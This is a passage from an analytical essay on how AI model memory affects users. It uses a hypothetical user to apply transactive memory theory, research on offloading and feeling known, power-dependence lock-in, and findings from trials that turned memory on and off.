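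$$10\sum_{t=1}^{52}\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+t}} \approx 122 \text{ of } 520$$

Now suppose that the assistant keeps 60% of the disclosures, or 312, and that whether it keeps one doesn't depend on whether Ruth recalls it. It then has stored 60% of the 398 she has forgotten, or about 239. Of the 122 she recalls, about 49 (40%) are missing from its memory. The table also shows what happens when one assumption changes.

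| Assumptions | Both | Assistant only | Ruth only | Neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 73 | 239 | 49 | 159 |
| Assistant keeps 10% instead of 60% | 12 | 40 | 110 | 358 |
| Ruth recalls 16.7% after one week instead of 71% | 17 | 295 | 11 | 197 |

The last row starts from how much of their own contributions people in *MEMCONS* recalled after a week, and keeps the same shape of decline. Ruth then recalls only 29 disclosures instead of 122, but the number that only the assistant retains rises by less than a quarter, and could not exceed 312 even if she forgot everything.

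Changing how much the assistant keeps makes a much bigger difference. If it keeps 10% of Ruth's disclosures, she has more private knowledge of their history than it does. They are even when it keeps about 23%, which is as many as she recalls. A short list of saved memories might fall below that level. A provider's archive of complete chats would be far above it, although the assistant may fail to find the right passage when it answers.

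The assumption that the two memories are independent is probably wrong, since both Ruth and the assistant are more likely to remember a worry she mentions every week. If the assistant kept everything she recalled, the number of disclosures known to it alone would fall from 239 to 190. But after a second year at the original settings, Ruth would recall about 181 of 1,040 disclosures, and the number known only to the assistant would have more than doubled to about 516.

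### The case for forgetting on both sides

Two friends also remember different parts of a conversation, but neither remembers so much more than the other. Judging by the figures from the 2024 experiment by Brown-Schmidt and colleagues, the listener alone remembered about 11% of what a speaker had said. In the original model, the assistant alone has 46% of what Ruth disclosed. The comparison is rough, but it probably understates the difference, because the listeners took their test after only 20 minutes and would have forgotten more later.

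Dorri and Zwick build on Mayer-Schönberger's *Delete* to argue that mutual forgetting protects people. Small offences and awkward moments fade, so they are easier to forgive or let go. People can change without others constantly holding their past against them, and neither side can bring up every old episode in an argument.

Dorri and Zwick rely mainly on memory research, such as findings that forgetting clears away irrelevant details and that people revise their life stories to suit their current goals. These findings make it plausible that forgetting helps people change, but they don't establish that people forgive because they forget. Forgiving could instead cause forgetting, since someone who has forgiven an insult might stop going over it and so remember it less well.

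Forgiveness is also the part of the argument that applies least to Ruth, who hasn't wronged the assistant, and the part about change applies better. If she stops shopping at night, a friend who only half remembers the habit will probably stop treating her as an overspender, but an assistant with an outdated entry may not.

The reply is that forgetting also hides things people would want to know. Dorri and Zwick give an example close to Ruth's, in which an AI financial adviser reminds a user that she regretted her impulsive purchases the previous January and suggests returning to a budgeting rule. They accept that this can help her but worry that it makes the AI the authority on what happened between it and the user. Someone who remembers each late-night purchase as a one-off will not see a pattern. The experiments on past attitudes strengthen this reply, because people who cannot remember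 holding a different view will struggle to notice that their view has changed, or that someone has changed it.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different people's forgetting. Ruth has more room to change when *others* forget what she was like, but she loses sight of patterns when she forgets them *herself*. A private diary would let her see the patterns without helping anyone else bring them up. Writing it might also improve her memory. The *MEMCONS* participants who wrote an account of their conversation soon afterwards recalled more of it a week later than their partners did. In Vanderbilt University's *Brown-Schmidt's study shows benefits, limits of contemporaneous notetaking on memory for conversation* (2023), Brown-Schmidt attributes this to the practice of recalling the conversation. If an assistant takes the notes, Ruth still gets a record but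 misses that practice.

But a diary helps only if she opens it, and she probably won't at 11:30 at night with a coat in her online basket. An assistant can use what it remembers of the pattern at that moment. How much this helps her depends partly on whether it does so openly. If it reminds her that in March she described her late-night spending, she learns that the pattern may be relevant and that the assistant remembers it. If it only adjusts its advice, she may make a better decision about the coat, but she won't know what the advice was based on.

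## What transactive memory theory predicts

Couples and colleagues also depend on memories that only one of them has. This usually works well because each knows roughly what the other remembers. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this transactive memory, a system in which people divide up what they remember and know whom to ask for the rest. *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Raymond and Erber, 1991) gives the example of someone who doesn't know where the candles are but can still find them in a blackout by asking a partner who does.

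According to transactive memory theory, it can be useful for two partners to remember different things, because remembering the same things duplicates effort. But this works only if each partner knows roughly what the other remembers, and Ruth doesn't know this about her assistant.

### Directory, allocation and retrieval

In *A Computer Network Model of Human Transactive Memory*, Wegner (1995) compared people who share memories with computers linked in a network, and named three processes that both need.

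*Directory updating* is learning who knows what. Each member's knowledge of this is their directory, and Wegner and his co-authors had earlier described how couples fill theirs in. People begin with stereotypes about age or sex. They make agreements, such as that one partner will handle the bills and so be the source for anything financial. They notice what the other person is good at. They also keep track of who has had access to which information, so they can presume that whoever took the phone call about Saturday's party knows when it starts.

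All of these work less well with an assistant. Ruth might start from the stereotype that computers never forget, or that chatbots start afresh with every chat, but neither fits today's products. She made no agreement in March about who would remember what. If she reasoned from access, she would conclude that the assistant remembers everything she has typed, which is often wrong.

*Information allocation* is assigning each new item to a member, ideally the one best placed to keep it. In a couple, the other partner then doesn't have to remember it. Ruth never handed over the job of remembering her March remark. The software made a copy, and she later forgot the remark.

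*Retrieval coordination* is planning how to find an item by using the directory. If Ruth asks, "What did we decide about my card limit?", she is using the software as one spouse uses another, and she needs a directory entry to think of asking. But the software can also retrieve the March remark on its own when she asks about a coat, which requires no directory entry on her part. A spouse can also recall Ruth's anxiety without being asked, but will usually mention it out loud.

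### The couples experiment

To test the theory, Wegner and colleagues recruited 59 couples on a university campus in Texas. Each couple had been dating for at least three months. Some people worked with their own partner and others with an opposite-sex stranger from another couple. Each pair studied 64 sentences on seven topics, such as food, history and television, and tried to remember an underlined word or phrase in each. They could not discuss the sentences, but they expected to take the memory test together.

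For some pairs, the experimenter also divided the topics, telling one person to remember the items on food and alcohol, for example, and the other to remember the rest. After five minutes on a jigsaw puzzle, the partners separated and wrote down what they could recall. The table shows the average number of items that at least one partner remembered.

| | Topics not assigned | Topics assigned |
|---|---:|---:|
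| Couples | 31.4 | 23.8 |
| Strangers | 27.6 | 30.1 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives the strangers' averages as 25.4 and 30.8, which show the same pattern.)

Without assigned topics, couples remembered about four more items than strangers. This fits the theory, but the advantage was modest, and the researchers describe it as not particularly robust. Couples did seem to have better directories, agreeing about which of them knew more on 5.5 of the seven topics, compared with 4.0 for strangers and 3.5 expected by chance.

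The harm from assigning topics was clearer. Couples who were assigned topics remembered nearly eight fewer items, a drop of about a quarter, while strangers did no worse and perhaps slightly better. The couples did no worse on the jigsaw, so the instructions had not simply upset them.

The researchers had expected the new plan to conflict with the one that each couple already used. If a man usually remembers directions and his girlfriend suddenly has to, both may try to remember them, or neither. But when the researchers analyzed the results more closely, they found that people in couples did worst, relative to strangers, on topics that they already considered their own and that the experimenter then assigned to them. They recalled 17% of these items, while strangers recalled 28%. A woman who knew more than her boyfriend about psychology would thus forget psychology items because the experimenter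 had assigned her that topic.

The paper suggests that spelling out an unspoken role may disrupt it, just as thinking about a tennis stroke can spoil it, or may make people unsure or overconfident. Nobody had predicted this result, and it comes from only 21 pairs with complete data, so the fall in recall is better established than the reason for it.

The benefits of remembering together may also depend on a couple's age or history. In *Reaping what they sow*, 20 older, long-married couples produced more relevant details about past events when remembering together than when remembering alone. Twenty young couples did not, perhaps because they already produced plenty alone.

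Providers of assistants also impose and change divisions of labour. Someone who learned in 2024 to tell ChatGPT "remember this", and to check the list afterwards, had a working arrangement until OpenAI made background synthesis the main system. The couples experiment suggests that such a change could make a person and an assistant work together less well for a while, even if the new system remembers more. This is only an analogy, because both partners in the Texas experiment were people, but it is a reason to judge a memory feature by more than the software's recall.

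### Three signs that a system exists

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely check what each member of a group remembers. Lewis (2003), in *Measuring transactive memory systems in the field*, therefore developed a 15-item questionnaire about three signs of a transactive memory system:

- *Specialisation* means that members know different things.
- *Credibility* means that they trust what the others know.
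- *Coordination* means that they can combine their knowledge smoothly.

She tested it on 124 laboratory teams, 64 teams of business students, and 27 teams from technology companies. *Transactive memory systems scale for couples* (2015) later adapted it for romantic partners, with statements such as "I have a lot of faith in my partner's expertise."

Lewis and Herndon (2011), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, warn that the signs indicate a transactive system only when they all appear together. A group can coordinate well because it has a strict hierarchy or a good schedule, even if nobody knows what anyone else remembers. Similarly, a user who gives an assistant orders and gets prompt answers may experience the exchange as very well coordinated even if the two do not form a transactive system.

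### What this implies for an assistant

The theory mainly predicts directory failure, in which a user who doesn't know what an assistant has stored cannot ask for a particular item or contest it. Ruth is in this position in November.

She can also overestimate the assistant's memory. Suppose she mentions in June that her car insurance expires on 3 October and trusts the assistant to remind her, but it never saved the date, so she ends up uninsured. In the earlier case she underestimated its memory and couldn't correct for its influence. *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations* proposes accuracy, meaning how correct members are about each other's expertise, as one measure of a transactive system, and both mistakes are failures by that measure.

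The theory also implies that Ruth will put less effort into remembering things she expects the assistant to store. If the assistant's contributions blend smoothly with her own thinking, she may mistake information stored in the assistant for her own knowledge. If she stops using the assistant, she will lose whatever she relied on it to remember.

These effects need not occur together. People offload what they *believe* the assistant remembers, whereas hidden influence comes from what they don't suspect it remembers. Ruth doesn't know that the assistant has a record of her March remark, so that record can't be why she didn't memorise it. A memory feature could weaken her grasp of her deadlines and also use her confidences without her noticing, but these would be separate problems with different remedies.

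### Remembering less because a computer remembers

The best-known evidence about offloading comes from *Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011). In one of its four studies, participants answered trivia questions and then named the colours of words on a screen. People are slower to name the colour of a word that is already on their minds. After hard questions, participants were slower with computer-related words, which the researchers took as a sign that not knowing an answer makes people think of computers.

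That study did not replicate when Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 prominent experiments with larger samples in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science between 2010 and 2015*. Thirteen of the 21 held up. The failure weakens the idea that hard questions automatically bring computers to mind, but the replication did not test whether people remember less of what a computer has saved.

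Other studies in the 2011 paper are more directly relevant to Ruth. People typed trivia statements into a computer and remembered them better when they believed the computer would erase them than when they believed it would save them. In another version, the computer filed the statements in folders with names like "Facts" and "Items". People were better at remembering which folder a statement was in than the statement itself. Transactive memory theory would predict this, because they kept the directory entry but not the content.

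Schooler and Storm (2021) found that people remembered saved information less well than deleted information only if they thought saving was reliable. It makes sense to stop remembering something only if the computer will have it later. So a user who has seen an assistant forget her employer's name may keep memorising things. As memory features improve, people will have more reason to trust them and may offload more, even if the products change in no other way.

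The British Psychological Society cautioned that the 2011 experiments did not involve the internet, and that writing the statements in a notebook or telling them to a friend might have had the same effect. This limits what the experiments show about Google, but makes it more plausible that their results apply to an assistant. If people offload memory to anything they expect to consult later, they should also offload it to an assistant with a good memory.

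The results are hard to apply to Ruth's remark because the participants were trying to remember trivia with no personal meaning, and the experimenters told them what the computer would do with it. ChatGPT saved most memories without being asked, so people may often not have expected it to keep them. Offloading therefore explains well why someone might not remember an insurance date she asked an assistant to keep, but it is a poor explanation of why Ruth forgot what she said in March, since ordinary forgetting is enough to explain that.

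The folder result may not carry over to assistants either. A folder's name gives people something distinctive to remember, but they reach everything an assistant has stored through the same text box. The equivalent directory entry is "the assistant might have it", which is easy to remember but doesn't narrow down what to ask for.

### Mistaking its knowledge for one's own

Ward (2021), in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*, reported eight experiments with 1,917 participants. People who used Google to answer general knowledge questions became more confident in their own memory and thinking than people who answered unaided. They also wrongly predicted that they would do better on a future test without the internet. Ward attributes the effect to the speed and smoothness of searching, which leave people little time to notice that they didn't know the answer.

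An assistant that answers in Ruth's own terms and already knows her circumstances should be at least as smooth. If it has been quietly adjusting her budget to allow for late-night purchases, she may conclude that she has become good with money. Her case differs from Ward's because she supplied the facts herself, so she would be partly right to regard them as her own knowledge. But she could wrongly credit herself with keeping those facts and connecting them.

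Ward's participants became overconfident, but Dorri and Zwick predict nearly the opposite. They propose that people who keep asking an AI what they decided or promised will come to see themselves as less capable of managing without it, especially if they lacked confidence to begin with.

Both could be right if the effect depends on whether people notice the help. Having to ask "What did I say I'd spend this month?" reminds Ruth that she has forgotten, but she gets no such reminder when the assistant builds the figure into its advice. If so, people would tend to feel dependent when they notice the assistant remembering for them, and to feel competent when they don't, even as their dependence grew. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same remembered information and telling only one of them where it came from.

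### People who say the AI doesn't know them

The 2026 research on generative AI partly contradicts the idea that an assistant knows too much. Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026), in *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, interviewed 14 people who regularly used generative AI for work, 11 of them daily or almost daily. The participants understood fairly well what the AI could do, but thought it knew little about their own abilities. One said he did not feel that the system knew him or his behaviour. Another said that everything was lost when he opened a different chat: "So it's always like a restart."

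Participants missed things that colleagues do without effort. A colleague knows what someone is working on and can skip the basics, or may come over unprompted to ask about that person's speciality. The AI waited for instructions, and participants compared it to an employee, an assistant or a service provider. They also checked its work more than they would check a colleague's. The researchers conclude from this that generative AI's memory is limited to the current conversation, with no lasting record of who knows what.

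Participants had to explain their background again and again, and would probably have welcomed an assistant that remembered it. This burden is a reason not to treat long-term memory as only a threat.

But the conclusion doesn't describe the products now on the market, most of which remember across chats by default. The paper does not date the interviews, and it cites nothing later than 2025, so the participants may have been using older versions. They may also have used work accounts with memory turned off. Some of their assistants may even have remembered things about them without the participants noticing. This would be directory failure, but the researchers interviewed people about their impressions and did not compare these with stored data.

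That possibility matters because of what people share when they expect an AI to forget. One participant with a background in psychology pasted their notes from diagnostic conversations into the AI to turn them into reports. A user who thinks each chat disappears has less reason to leave names out of such notes.

A larger study, *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026), surveyed 645 students in the United States and 246 in Türkiye, using a questionnaire that extends Lewis's signs to generative AI. Practical experience with the tool was related to critical thinking only through dividing and coordinating the work with the AI and through actively reworking its output. Confidence in the partnership had no direct link to critical thinking.

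This suggests that how people share work with an AI matters more than how much they use it, and that dividing up mental work isn't always a way of avoiding thought. But the survey took place at one time, so it cannot show that good coordination *causes* critical thinking. It also measured critical thinking with a single yes-or-no question about whether the student had ever thought critically on a particular task.

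Akgun and Toker also discuss an earlier survey by Lee and colleagues, in which 319 knowledge workers described 936 tasks they had done with generative AI. The workers reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI, and more when they were confident in themselves. Among people, credibility is a sign that a transactive system is working, since a man who trusts his wife's memory for birthdays doesn't need to check it. With AI, the same trust may mean that nobody catches errors. An unchecked memory entry is worse than an unchecked answer because the assistant may keep using it for months.

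People can also do a lot of the remembering for an AI. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (Çögenli, 2026) describes a researcher who worked separately with Claude and ChatGPT to analyse the same record of an app project. The record covered 843 turns over five sessions between a founder without technical training and an AI assistant. Both analyses shifted from what the AI could recall to whether the project's history remained usable. The analysis developed with Claude focused on "continuity labour", the work needed to keep the collaboration going. One project can't show how common this is, but the finding fits the interviews, in which people restored the context themselves.

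None of these studies compared what users thought an assistant had stored about them with what it had actually stored, so they did not test the central prediction. Researchers could test it fairly simply by asking people who donate their accounts to guess which facts are in memory before seeing the list, then counting the entries they miss and the ones they wrongly expect.

### What it costs to leave

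Wegner and colleagues suggested that the end of a relationship disrupts memory as well as emotions. Each person loses access to what the other knew and must keep track of things that used to be the other's job. A new partner doesn't solve this at once, because the new couple has to build its own directory and old habits interfere. Wegner and colleagues offered this as a comment on their results. Their experiment did not follow anyone through a break-up.

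Experiments on work groups offer some support. Lewis and Herndon describe a study in which grols learned to assemble a product together and then had one member replaced. The groups kept using their old division of labour even though it no longer suited their members, and this hurt their performance. When the researchers prompted groups to think about what each member knew, the problem disappeared, and those groups did better than groups whose members had stayed the same. Someone who changes assistants might likewise benefit from first asking what she has relied on the old one to remember.

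The cost of leaving can also give a provider power. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), Emerson expressed his principle as an equation:

$$P_{AB} = D_{BA}$$

A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence increases with how much B wants something A controls and decreases with how easily B can get it elsewhere. Dorri and Zwick apply this to memory by treating access to the shared history as what the provider controls.

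Some invented numbers show how this might work for Ruth. Suppose that her assistant's knowledge of her history saves her 20 minutes a week that she would otherwise spend explaining things. A rival product would save her a further 5 minutes a week because it is better in other ways. But it would start with no history and take 26 weeks to catch up, improving steadily. While it did so, she would lose

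$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 26 \times 20 = 260 \text{ minutes}$$

The rival's advantage of 5 minutes a week would take 52 weeks to make up for this. If Ruth doubts that she will still be using the rival in a year, she has good reason to stay with the worse product. Her provider therefore has power over her in Emerson's sense, because it can let its service fall somewhat behind, or raise the price a little, without losing her.

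Now suppose that she can take half of the useful history with her, as far as export tools and portability rights allow. The rival would start 10 minutes a week behind and catch up in 13 weeks, so the loss would be

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 13 \times 10 = 65 \text{ minutes}$$

The benefits of moving would make up for the loss in 13 weeks. Transferring half the history removes three quarters of that loss, because the gap is smaller and closes sooner. This assumes that the new assistant improves steadily. If it learned the most useful facts in its first few days, the loss would be small even without any transfer.

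Ruth could also become less dependent on the assistant while still using it. If she kept her own notes on her budget, or used a second assistant for some subjects, she would have another source for part of what the first one remembers. Or she could want less from it, for instance by using it for recipes and discussing money with a friend.

The provider also depends on Ruth, but it has many other customers and would lose little if she left. Emerson's principle applies in both directions, and Ruth depends on the provider more than it depends on her, so the provider has the advantage. If many users could leave easily, the threat of losing them would be more serious, and even those who stayed might get better treatment.

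Switching to another assistant takes time, and Dorri and Zwick argue that it also becomes psychologically harder when the history includes intimate disclosures, relationship problems and ways of coping. They expect these barriers to help leading firms keep their customers and to concentrate the market. But someone who has confided too much may want to switch to an assistant that knows nothing about them.

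Directory failure complicates the calculation, because Ruth has to guess at the 20 minutes. If she believes the assistant knows her deeply when it has saved only a few trivial facts, she may stay to keep a history that mostly doesn't exist. Her belief alone then gives the provider power. If she doesn't realise how much the assistant's advice relies on what it remembers, she may leave too readily. She may not notice the loss even afterwards, because a new assistant can answer her question about a coat without mentioning that it doesn't know she shops when she is anxious.

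Leaving also ends only the power that comes from Ruth's need for the service, which is the kind Emerson's principle covers. The old provider may still have her March remark after she leaves, whether or not she needs anything from the company.

### A partner or a store that talks

Psychologists had long counted notebooks and diaries as external memory, so an assistant could be part of someone's memory without being a partner in a transactive system, whose members have to remember for each other. Lewis and Herndon argue that, besides sharing an understanding of who knows what, the members must know different things and must take in, store and retrieve information together. In their account, these joint processes must also keep changing what the members know about each other.

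An assistant meets more of these conditions than a notebook does. It can store and retrieve information that Ruth has forgotten, and it can combine facts into knowledge that no member had before, which Lewis and Herndon call integrations. The assistant would produce an integration if it connected Ruth's insomnia in June with her credit card question in September, even if current systems often fail at this. Akgun and Toker also cite a framework by Hopf and colleagues in which people start to treat an intelligent agent as part of their transactive memory once it has shown enough mastery of a task.

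The case against is stronger for the shared history between a user and an assistant. Ruth has no reliable directory of what the assistant remembers. The assistant may have a detailed profile of her interests, but the memory systems described so far don't track which of her disclosures she still remembers. A husband may notice that his wife has forgotten a promise and remind her, but an assistant that has only the promise on file can't tell whether a reminder would be useful or tedious.

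Ruth and the assistant also never agreed on who would be responsible for what. When one partner in a couple takes over the bills, the other knows who was responsible if one goes unpaid. Without that agreement, Ruth may not find out that the assistant never saved something until she needs it.

Lewis and Herndon also expect transactive systems to help most when members share the same goals. If their goals conflict, a member who knows who has which expertise can use that knowledge for their own purposes, and experts may withhold useful information. Ruth wants to avoid a bad purchase. The company that runs her assistant may want that too, but it also wants her to keep using the product, and possibly to buy things through it.

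For someone in Ruth's position, the assistant is closer to an external store that talks than to a partner in a transactive system. It could become more like a partner if the user regularly told it what to remember, checked what it had saved and was clearly told when it used those memories. She would then have a directory and an agreed division of labour, though the assistant would still have little information about what she had forgotten.

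Wegner's theory assumes that people consult an external store when they remember that it holds the information, so a forgotten notebook has no effect. In a couple, directory failure, where one partner forgets what the other knows, mostly means that useful knowledge goes unused. An AI assistant's memory is also an external store, but the assistant can still use what its user has forgotten.

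## What research on close relationships predicts about being known

People who confide in an assistant may want it to understand them as well as keep useful information. When Ruth mentioned her anxiety in March, she may have been hoping for sympathy along with the budget. Psychologists have found that people are happier in relationships where they feel known. Their research gives some reasons to expect that people will tell an assistant more if it remembers what they say, and other reasons to expect that they will tell it less.

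### How confiding builds closeness

In 1973 the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor proposed social penetration theory, in which relationships deepen step by step as people reveal more about themselves. As Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues explain in *Tailored to you* (2026), disclosure grows in breadth (the range of topics, and how much time and detail people give them) and in depth (how intimate it is). People also weigh the rewards of each step against its costs. Ruth would therefore start with rent and groceries, and mention her anxiety only if that went well.

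Each step relies on the listener remembering the earlier ones. If a friend forgot everything Ruth had told her, their next conversation would have to start with rent and groceries again, as every chat does with an assistant that has no memory.

Disclosure also tends to go in both directions. In 2013 Susan Sprecher and colleagues published an experiment in which pairs of strangers got to know each other over video calls. Some pairs took turns asking and answering personal questions. In the other pairs, one person asked all the questions in the first conversation, and the two swapped roles for the second. The pairs who took turns liked each other more and felt closer after the first conversation. This difference remained after the second, even though by then everyone had both asked and answered.

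An assistant can imitate this. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) cites a three-week study by Lee and colleagues in which a chatbot that disclosed things about itself drew deeper disclosures from its users. But when two friends exchange secrets, each has a reason to be discreet about the other's, while a chatbot risks nothing by disclosing. Ruth's assistant can claim a weakness for expensive coats, but remembering this gives her no hold over the company.

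Intimacy may not require reciprocity. In a model Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver published in 1988, confiding creates intimacy when the speaker feels the listener understands, values and cares about her. A good listener can convey this without revealing much personal information. Remembering helps because it shows that the listener took in what she said. If the assistant asked Ruth in April whether she was still having anxious evenings, she might feel more understood than she had in March.

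### What people infer from being remembered

Being forgotten can hurt because people treat memory as a sign of what matters to someone. Ray, Gomillion and colleagues tested this idea with a diary study in *On Being Forgotten* (2019). For two weeks, 56 students recorded each time someone forgot something about them, such as their name or that they had been at a party. They recorded 461 incidents, about eight each.

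After each incident, the students rated how important they felt to the person who had forgotten. The average was 3.73 on a scale where 4 meant no change, a drop of about a third of a standard deviation. They also felt slightly less close to the person. In more than three quarters of cases they found an excuse, such as that the person had met too many new people that week, but even then they felt a little less important.

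The researchers then ran an experiment in which 44 people each exchanged increasingly personal questions and answers with a partner who was secretly working for the research team. The participants later saw notes suggesting that this partner had either remembered the conversation well or forgotten most of it. Those whose partner seemed to have forgotten felt less important and liked the partner less, while the others showed no reliable change in either. The sample was small, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit of being remembered, but the result suggests that people expect others to remember them and mainly notice being forgotten.

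So the effect of an assistant's memory may depend on what its user is used to. Someone who expects every chat to start afresh may be delighted when the assistant remembers her dog. A year later she may take this for granted and notice only the mistakes. Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, quote a student who gave up on building a relationship with a conversational agent after it forgot their cat's name, and then used it for speaking practice.

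An assistant's memory is weak evidence that Ruth matters to anyone. A friend has limited attention and has to use some of it to remember her worries, whereas software needs almost no resources to save a remark and would presumably do the same for anyone who typed it. People may or may not take this difference into account in practice.

### Feeling known

*Feeling known predicts relationship satisfaction* (Schroeder and Fishbach, 2024) compares how feeling known by someone and feeling that one knows them relate to satisfaction with the relationship. In one of its seven studies, 406 people rated how well a parent or sibling knew their moods, goals and opinions, how well they knew the same things about that relative, and how good the relationship was. Feeling known predicted satisfaction about three times as strongly as feeling that one knew the relative, with standardised coefficients of 0.59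 and 0.18. Among 100 people in romantic relationships, the coefficients were 0.64 and 0.03.

These are correlations, and people who are happy with a relationship may assume that their partner knows them well. For a more direct test, the researchers asked 403 people to think of a friend. Some thought of a friend who knew them better than they knew the friend, and others thought of a friend they knew better than the friend knew them. Participants' average satisfaction with the friendship was 5.25 out of 7 when the friend knew more and 5.01 when the friend knew less, a difference of 0.21 standard deviations.

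This suggests that being the better-known partner can be pleasant, which is encouraging for assistants. But the study compared only two kinds of friendship, both lopsided, so it doesn't show that people are happiest when the other side knows more. The friends were also people, whom participants could get to know if they wanted.

Schroeder and Fishbach think feeling known matters because it helps people feel supported. They expected feeling known to lose its advantage in relationships that provided little support, but their planned test did not show this, and only an alternative analysis gave the idea some backing. If they are right, Ruth should want her assistant to know about her anxiety only as long as she believes it will use the information to help her.

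All these results concern *feeling* known, which can differ from being known. Ruth has forgotten her March remark, so her assistant's record of it cannot by itself make her feel known in November. An assistant that remembered little but replied warmly might make her feel more known than one that kept an accurate record of her last eight months but never mentioned it.

### Two opposed predictions

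This research supports two opposing predictions about memory in assistants. Memory could feel like care, because an assistant that follows up on Ruth's worries would seem responsive. She would then feel known and tell it more. But it could also feel like exposure, since Ruth takes all the risk in confiding, learns nothing comparable in return and adds to a lasting record. In that case, she might start censoring herself.

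A fair test would randomly assign people to an assistant with or without memory. If being remembered feels like care, people whose assistant has memory should feel closer to it and disclose more, especially about sensitive subjects. If it feels like exposure, they should disclose less, find the assistant creepier and regret more of what they said. Those effects should be stronger when the assistant makes its memory obvious, because users can't feel exposed by a record they aren't thinking about.

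Finding no average difference would be harder to interpret, because some people might open up while others held back. People may not notice that they have begun to share more or less, so counts of what they disclosed are better evidence than their own ratings of how much they shared.

### Trials that switched memory on and off

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells an assistant with memory, ran a trial close to this design. Their 992 participants discussed personal relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier sessions, another group's received their answers to a questionnaire, and the control group's retained nothing. The table compares the memory group with the control group.

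| Outcome | Effect of memory, in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Closeness to the chatbot | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Disclosure, as participants rated it | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Disclosures counted in the conversations | 0.25 | 0.052 |
| Regret about sharing and decisions | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Finding the chatbot creepy | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| Thinking it acceptable to seek advice from chatbots | −0.23 | 0.003 |
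| Thinking it acceptable to seek care from chatbots | −0.16 | 0.036 |

(The researchers corrected the first four p-values for multiple comparisons.)

Memory made almost no difference to closeness, although people in the memory group noticed that their chatbot knew more about them. Participants in all groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days went by. Regular conversation seems to have mattered more than the chatbot's memory.

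The best evidence for the care prediction is the number of disclosures, which averaged 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without, and rose faster from day to day in the memory group. This was an exploratory analysis that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, people disclosed more when the chatbot had memory, even though they didn't think of their conversations as more intimate. That would widen the gap between what users and assistants remember, because people would have trouble keeping track of disclosures they didn't notice making.

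The exposure prediction had less support, since memory increased neither regret nor creepiness. Yet at the end of the week, the memory group was less accepting than the control group of seeking advice or care from chatbots. Perhaps memory made some people uneasy about chatbots in general without affecting how they judged their own.

It is hard to attribute any of these differences to memory alone, because the memory group's chatbot also had instructions to personalise its replies, which the control group's chatbot did not. On the first day, when the chatbot had no earlier sessions to remember, the memory group was already 0.35 standard deviations less willing to follow its advice than the control group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions caused this gap.

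*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer trial, which recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly decided whether the model could use a participant's chat history. Access to the history had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model. Akbulut and colleagues, summarising the same trial, report no effect on social or emotional health either, but add that access made people more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool.

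Kirk and colleagues also varied how much the model behaved as if it wanted a relationship, using humour, simulated emotion and disclosures about itself. People who used the friendlier versions felt about 10 points more understood on a 100-point scale than people who used the colder ones, and about 2.5 points more comfortable sharing personal information. Talking about emotional subjects instead of politics raised that comfort by 6.7 points. So a model's manner and the topic of conversation can affect how readily people open up, apart from anything the model remembers. The researchers varied the friendly behaviours together, so they could not isolate the effect of the model's disclosures about itself.

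Participants in these trials had only five days or four weeks to forget what they had said, so they would probably remember many of the things a chatbot brought up. Ruth has had eight months to forget. Neither trial randomly assigned people to hear a chatbot raise something they no longer remembered saying.

### When people notice the memory

How an assistant shows that it remembers may matter as much as whether it remembers. In Cox, Lee and Ooi's *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions* (2023), 169 people talked to a chatbot about flossing over three weeks. For each group, the chatbot either quoted people's earlier words exactly, paraphrased them or made no explicit reference to them. People found it more intelligent and engaging when it quoted or paraphrased them, but the exact quotations also raised privacy concerns. An exact quotation makes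 it obvious that the chatbot has a transcript, while a paraphrase is closer to how a friend remembers. Quoting a remark like Ruth's might raise more concern than quoting what someone said about flossing.

Knowing in advance that an assistant will remember can also make people careful. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compared a chatbot presented as familiar with one presented as a stranger. Participants were more concerned about emotional questions from the familiar one. One participant with the stranger said that it wouldn't remember anything, "so I YOLO'd and shared personal info". People confide in strangers on trains for similar reasons. Unless users can turn the memory feature off, they lose the option of confiding in a chatbot that won't remember.

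The evidence from repeated use is more favourable to memory. Sumida and colleagues had 24 students talk to a voice agent for about five minutes a day over ten sessions. When a student rated the agent one point higher for remembering and understanding them, their comfort with personal topics was 0.165 points higher at the next session, on a seven-point scale. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites research on CareCall, a public health check-in system, in which long-term memory was associated with greater familiarity and more disclosure about health.

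But every student in the voice-agent study had the version with memory, and one of the two questions about memory was whether the agent "understands me". Enjoying one session also predicted feeling remembered at the next, with a coefficient of 0.343. Students may have felt remembered partly because they already liked talking to the agent. This would explain how people can feel remembered and open up even though switching memory on has little effect by itself.

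Quan and colleagues found more mixed results when 19 people used an emotional support companion several times a day for two weeks. At the end, participants rated its ability to develop an understanding of them at 5.37 out of 7 on average. But 12 said it had forgotten something, and nine said their corrections had not lasted or they had eventually stopped correcting it. One participant was pleasantly surprised when it recalled a small thing mentioned only once, a week or two earlier. The companion told another that going to a café after work, instead of straight home, was a very good change.

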